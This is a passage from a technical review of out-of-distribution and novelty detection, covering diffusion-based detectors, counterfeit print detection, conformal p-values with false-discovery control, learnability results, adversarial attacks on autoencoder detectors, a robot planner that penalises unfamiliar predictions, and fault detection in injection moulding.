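| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.427 | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| All 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity alone beats EigenScore on average. Adding reconstruction error helps most for the model trained on house numbers, because photographs are harder to denoise than house numbers and the error ranks them correctly. It hurts on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the error ranks the images almost exactly backwards. On CIFAR-100 against faces, reconstruction error alone does better than DUO. A user with only in-distribution images has no reliable way to know which case applies.

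DDPM-OOD ranks third of the 13 methods in the benchmark, ahead of four of the five rival diffusion methods from 2024 to 2026. Its perceptual distance still works well on most of these pairs. But with a model trained on ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.208 against SVHN, while DUO scored 0.952.

The dataset pairs that most resemble novelty detection remain difficult. DUO separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well in one direction but poorly in the other. In a test on simulated robot movements, it easily detected random behaviour, but its AUROC was only 0.513 to 0.579 when the foreign movements resembled part of the training data.

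DUO is much faster than EigenScore. It needs 197 network runs and 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore needs 7,000 runs and 9.48 seconds. Inpainting needs 10,000 runs and over three minutes.

These results come from a preprint and have not been independently replicated. DUO shares an author with EigenScore and follows its test protocol, so their similar results are not independent evidence that measuring uncertainty works. The benchmark used only 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD images per pair, although DUO's average varied little across five random seeds (standard deviation 0.005).

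The scores for rival methods also need some caution. Javid and colleagues give inpainting an AUROC of 0.821 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far below the 0.992 that Yang and colleagues list. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the two papers give 0.748 and 0.985. But they agree almost exactly on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.601 and 0.607. Something about the set-up evidently has a large effect on the SVHN scores, but neither paper explains the difference.

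### Counterfeit print patterns

Reconstruction should work better when the foreign inputs are harder to rebuild than the familiar ones. In a July 2026 preprint, *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues study a task where this is plausible. Manufacturers print fine black-and-white patterns on products because copies of the patterns lose detail. A counterfeiter can scan a genuine print, use a neural network to estimate the original pattern, and print it again. The copy looks almost identical but contains traces of the extra printing and scanning.

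The detector trains only on genuine prints, but from two printers, so it has two in-distribution classes. It uses a diffusion model that receives a scanned print together with the name of a printer and rebuilds the original digital pattern, which the manufacturer has on file. To check a new print, the detector proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model with the name of each genuine printer and keep the one with the lower denoising error.
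2. Hide half of the original pattern in a checkerboard arrangement, have the model rebuild it, and measure the error on the hidden half only.
3. Swap the hidden and visible halves, repeat the measurement and average the two errors.
4. Reject the print if the average exceeds a threshold set from genuine prints alone.

The second step adapts inpainting and hides part of the pattern from the model, because a model that saw the whole pattern could rebuild much of it without using the subtle marks that a printer leaves. The two masks raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.975.

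The best earlier method reached 0.962, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The difference was clearer at the chosen threshold, where the new detector accepted 1.0% of counterfeits and rejected 10.1% of genuine prints. These two error rates averaged 5.5%, compared with 10.6% for the earlier method. The new detector rejected 18.0% of genuine prints from one printer and 2.1% from the other because both had to share a threshold.

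A counterfeit has been printed one more time than a genuine print, so it probably gives the model less accurate information about the original pattern. In terms of Proposition 1, the difference in difficulty would then favour detection, unlike with house numbers and photographs. Atoki and colleagues did not measure this difference, and their results have not been independently replicated. They tested a single dataset of 720 patterns, in which the counterfeits came from the same two printers as the genuine prints. No one has tested the detector on counterfeits from a third printer.

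## What a one-class detector can promise about out-of-distribution inputs in use

A manufacturer that uses Atoki and colleagues' counterfeit detector can check its false-alarm rate at any time by running more genuine prints through it. But the miss rate applies only to the counterfeits in the researchers' test, and it could change if a counterfeiter uses a different printer.

For any one-class detector, in-class examples are enough to guarantee a limit on false alarms, but no number of them can guarantee a detection rate for unknown inputs.

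### Conformal p-values

A threshold that 5% of held-back in-class examples exceed gives a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn this into a precise guarantee, whatever the novelty score. The user trains the detector on part of the in-class data and keeps n other examples for calibration. If stranger inputs get higher scores, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

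p(x) = (1 + #{i : s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)}) / (n + 1)

where # counts the calibration examples xᵢ that score at least as high as x.

Suppose the user keeps 19 cat photographs for calibration. The p-value of a new image is 1/20, or 0.05, if none of them scores higher than it, and 2/20, or 0.10, if one does. When the new image is itself a cat, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks highest one time in 20. Rejecting every image with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives false alarms on 5% of cats. With n calibration examples, the p-value can't go below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples.

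This argument holds however bad the score is. A detector that scored images at random would still reject only 5% of cats, but it would accept 95% of dogs. If the score measures something other than novelty, as Li and colleagues argue is true of most OOD detectors, the p-value also measures that other thing.

The argument holds only if the new in-class input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Calibrating on the training images breaks this assumption, because a network usually reconstructs the images it trained on better than new ones. A change of camera can also break it.

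The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so the true false-alarm rate with any one set can be higher. Bates and colleagues use a known formula for how much this rate varies. With 100 calibration examples and a limit of 10%, the formula implies that about one user in 18 gets a true rate above 15%. With 1,600 examples, a rate of 12% is very unlikely, but a user who wants a limit of 1% could still get 1.5%.

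Bates and colleagues therefore also offer larger p-values that keep the limit for a chosen share of users, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector misses more novelties.

### Alarms when novelties are rare

Suppose a detector flags 80% of out-of-class inputs and 5% of in-class inputs. If it receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are out-of-class, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 out-of-class inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 14% of its 575 alarms are correct, compared with 94% on a test set with equal numbers of in-class and out-of-class inputs.

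AUROC is the same in both cases, so it does not reveal this problem. If the scores of both kinds of input follow bell curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96, about the same as PANDA's on CIFAR-10.

Someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m inputs and a limit α, it works as follows:

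1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Raise an alarm on the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration examples, so they tend to be too high or too low together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still stays within its limit, again on average over calibration sets. Other methods, such as Fisher's test, are less robust. Fisher's test combines a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any outliers. When there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, its actual false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

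In the example with bell curves, limiting false discoveries to 20% would force the false-alarm rate down to about 0.05%. The detector would then raise about 26 alarms, 21 of them correct, and miss the other 79 novelties. P-values that small require at least 1,999 calibration examples. With only 1,000, the procedure can raise either no alarms or at least 50, and with this detector it would usually raise none.

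*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to inputs that are odd only in context. For example, hundreds of bicycle rentals in one hour may be ordinary at 8:00 but very odd at 3:00. A detector should therefore compare each hour with similar hours, but this leaves few calibration examples for each comparison.

Their method also draws on the other test inputs, weighted to correct for the novelties among them. It uses both sources to estimate how unusual each value is for its hour, then ranks that estimate against the calibration examples with the usual formula. The p-values remain valid, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone no longer guarantees the limit on false discoveries, so Wu and colleagues replace it with a longer procedure that recomputes the p-values for each test input.

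They tested the method on house sales and bicycle rentals, with a limit of 0.20 on the false discovery rate. These are the results when the score is the error of a prediction model:

| Method | Houses: false share of alarms | Houses: novelties found | Bicycles: false share of alarms | Bicycles: novelties found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal p-values | 0.150 | 0.565 | 0.145 | 0.258 |
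| Earlier method for context | 0.168 | 0.615 | 0.238 | 0.393 |
| New method | 0.152 | 0.792 | 0.158 | 0.573 |

The earlier method exceeds the limit on the bicycle data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to dependence between hours, which violates exchangeability. Their own guarantee also assumes that the context, such as the hour of day, has the same distribution in the calibration and test data.

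No theorem guarantees that a detector will find a minimum share of novelties. For the bicycle data, Wu and colleagues made the novelties by adding a large number to 10% of the counts. For the houses, they labelled as novelties the 10% of sales with the highest scores under a model trained on the whole dataset. A score based on prediction error should do well on both of these kinds of novelty, so the method could find far fewer novelties of other kinds.

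### Why detection has no matching guarantee

A detector that accepts any inputs cannot guarantee a minimum detection rate for every kind of out-of-class input, because inputs of some kind could all fall inside the region it accepts.

Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asks a milder question, whether OOD detection is learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense. A problem is learnable in this sense if a learner given enough examples very probably gets close to the best result available. Fang finds a necessary condition for learnability and uses it to prove that no learner can succeed in some settings. Some of the assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and Fang also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings.

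More training data can fail to help, as a made-up case with counterfeits shows. Suppose that out of every 1,000 genuine prints, 100 have a certain smudge, and that out of an equal number of counterfeits, either 50 or 200 have it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule accepts smudged prints in the first case and rejects them in the second. The training data contain only genuine prints, so they look the same in both cases, and any rule learned from them is wrong about smudged prints in one of the cases.

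Learning becomes possible if a known gap separates in-class from out-of-class inputs. Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and every out-of-class number is at least 0.01 from every in-class number. A detector that accepts only inputs less than 0.01 from a training example never accepts an out-of-class number. It raises a false alarm when an in-class number has no training example that close. With 1,000 training examples, the average false-alarm rate is below 3.7% wherever the in-class numbers lie, which can be shown by dividing the range into 100 intervals of width 0.01.

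If the gap could be of any size, no fixed number of examples would be enough for every case. But if the detector slowly reduced its accepting distance as data accumulated, it would eventually succeed for any particular gap.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, build on this difference. A problem is uniformly learnable if the same number of examples is enough for every distribution under consideration, and non-uniformly learnable if the number may depend on the distribution. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. These results are encouraging, but a user who doesn't know the size of the gap can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

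The numerical example also depends on having a single measurement. Dividing the range of values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image into 100 intervals gives 100⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so the same argument provides no useful guarantee. Some handwritten 7s are also so close to some 9s that there may be no gap between the two digits.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

A counterfeiter who knows about the detector can adjust each copy until it passes. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) measured the effect of such adjustments in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*. They altered every test image, raising the reconstruction error of in-class images and lowering that of out-of-class images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and at most 25 on MNIST.

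They tested seven detectors built on autoencoders, including ALOCC and GPND. On MNIST, the AUROC of a plain autoencoder fell from 0.964 to 0.051, and that of ALOCC fell from 0.961 to 0.141. None of the seven stayed above 0.295. On CIFAR-10, the detectors started out barely better than chance, and none stayed above 0.141.

The attack almost reversed the ranking, partly because Lo and colleagues changed both kinds of image. A counterfeiter can change only the counterfeits, which would probably affect the ranking less.

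The opponent doesn't need a copy of the detector. When Lo and colleagues computed the changes on a different network, the plain autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.550 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10, though only to 0.790 on MNIST.

The usual defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, which adds the attack's perturbations to the training images. A one-class detector trains only on in-class images, so the defence can perturb only those. On MNIST, this training raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC under attack from 0.051 to 0.357.

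Lo and colleagues added a step that simplifies the code before it reaches the decoder. The step applies PCA twice, once across the code's channels and once across its positions, and keeps only a few patterns learned from in-class images. This removes most of the opponent's changes, because they do not fit these patterns. The detector can still work after losing this much information because it has to rebuild only one class.

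Together with adversarial training, this raised the AUROC under attack to 0.706 on MNIST, but only to 0.246 on CIFAR-10 and 0.243 on MVTec's industrial products. Without an attack, the combined method was slightly better than the plain autoencoder on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and slightly worse on MVTec. Robust training recovers a large part of the AUROC lost to the attack on digits, and much less on photographs. The experiments tested only autoencoder-based detectors, so they do not show how well detectors built on pretrained features or diffusion models would withstand attacks.

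A conformal p-value guarantees a limit on false alarms for ordinary in-class inputs, but it offers no protection against an opponent's out-of-class inputs.

### A robot that avoids unfamiliar predictions

An automatic search can exploit a detector's or a model's mistakes even if nobody intends it to. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) studies robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after each action. The planner samples many random sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, and samples new ones around them. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar sequence will succeed, the planner tends to pick it.

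Their system, WM-VAE, represents each scene by features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network. A variational autoencoder trains on the features of the same images as the world model. During planning, it reconstructs every predicted scene, and the reconstruction errors count against the plan:

cost = distance to goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors)

Suppose w is 0.25. A plan that seems to end 1.0 from the goal, with errors that sum to 4, scores 2.0. A plan that ends 1.5 from the goal, with errors that sum to 1, scores 1.75, so the planner chooses it for its lower score.

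Jing and Boularias tested this in simulation, with a robot arm that pushed small particles, pushed a rope, or moved a piece of cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 recorded sequences per task. The table gives the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the final arrangement is from the goal:

| Task | w = 0 (no novelty detection) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
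|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results use the best weight for each task, which reduces the distance by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. A user would have to choose the weight beforehand. With a weight of 0.25 for all three tasks, the reductions are 7%, 18% and 42%. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the cloth results rise and fall as the weight grows, so some of the differences are probably noise. But 11 of the 12 results with novelty detection are better than those without it, which is fair evidence that it helps.

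The reconstruction error is used here as a penalty with no threshold, so the robot can still choose an unfamiliar plan if it is predicted to end close enough to the goal. The autoencoder also receives only the predicted scene. If the world model wrongly predicts a familiar scene after an unfamiliar action, the reconstruction error will be low. Detecting this mistake would require checking whether the scene is plausible given the action, which is the kind of novelty in context that Wu and colleagues study.

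Jing and Boularias report that the predicted scenes looked closer to the real outcomes when they used the reconstruction error. They do not report how often a high error coincided with a wrong prediction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting novelty. They also acknowledge that the method makes the planner avoid unseen states, which would include useful ones.

### Unknown faults in injection moulding

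In *MouldIt*, Ayad (2026) tests a detector for factories that make plastic parts by injecting melted material into a mould. A sensor records the pressure during each cycle, and a variational autoencoder reconstructs the curve. The network also learns to classify known faults, so this is not pure one-class training. To test whether the detector catches unknown faults, Ayad leaves out one kind of fault at a time and trains on normal cycles and the remaining faults.

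The novelty score combines two measurements:

N(x) = max(L(x), R(x)/η)

R is the reconstruction error, and η is the error that 95% of held-back known cycles stay below. L is the Mahalanobis distance from the cycle's code to the nearest known class, divided by the distance that 95% of that class's held-back cycles stay within. If a cycle's code lies well inside a known class, at L = 0.6, but its reconstruction error is 1.4 times η, the score N is 1.4. The detector raises an alarm when N exceeds a threshold that 5% of held-back known cycles exceed.

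With the largest training set, which had about 16,000 cycles before splitting, the detector caught 80.6% of unknown faults from pressure alone. PCA with the same kind of score caught 73.5%. The table gives the percentage caught for each fault, and which part of the network's score caught it:

| Unknown fault | PCA, total | Network, total | Code distance only | Reconstruction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
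| Machine drift | 39 | 42 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Too little or too much material | 33 | 69 | 29 | 1 | 40 |
| Second rise in pressure | 95 | 92 | 0 | 64 | 27 |
| Shifted timing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Early freezing at the inlet | 100 | 100 | 0 | 11 | 89 |

The code distance alone would have missed most of the second rises in pressure, and the reconstruction error alone would have missed many parts with too little or too much material.

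That second fault is a practical version of the point (100,100), which PCA reconstructed perfectly although it was far from the training data. Too much or too little material scales the pressure curve up or down, and PCA can reproduce a scaled curve almost exactly. It reconstructed these faulty cycles better than the known ones, and its reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.410, compared with 0.806 for the network's.

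Adding a temperature sensor and two ultrasound sensors raised detection to 100%, compared with 97.8% for PCA. Some faults directly affect the new sensors' readings, but two of the faults that had been hard to detect do not. Ayad suggests that the larger set of known faults or the links between sensors may have improved the codes, but tested neither explanation.

Ayad generated all of these synthetic cycles from one recorded cycle of one part and chose the size of each fault, so the percentages are not estimates for a real factory. The code distance also fits a single Gaussian to each known class, but the class for too little or too much material has two separate groups, so an unknown fault that falls between them is mistaken for a known one.

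Ayad considers a 5% false alarm rate high for production. Using pressure alone, the detector has almost the same rates as in the earlier example. If 1% of 10,000 parts had an unknown fault and the rest were normal, about 14% of its alarms would be for faulty parts.

### Checks before relying on a reconstruction score

A user can find some blind spots by altering real in-class examples. Scaling a few normal pressure curves by 10% or 20% would have exposed PCA's weakness before any faulty part appeared. Shifting examples or averaging two of them tests other ways a model can reconstruct too much. Searching a neural network's latent space for images with low reconstruction errors is also worthwhile, since Bouman and Heskes found clearly wrong ones that way.

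If some faults are already known, the user can leave out each one in turn, as Ayad did. The worst result is more informative than the average. The average was 80.6%, but the figure for machine drift was 42%, and the next new fault could be even harder to detect. Recording the code distance and the reconstruction error separately shows which faults are detected by only one of them.

When the score is meant to warn of another model's mistakes, the user should compare it with those mistakes. A robot can do this without labelled novelties. After each action, it compares the predicted scene with the real one and records whether the reconstruction error was high when the prediction was bad.

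The false-alarm limit needs checking again after the detector goes into use, because machines wear and cameras change. With a limit of 5%, 200 new parts that inspectors have judged good should produce about 10 alarms. If they produce 25, conditions have almost certainly changed, and the user needs new calibration examples and perhaps a new model.
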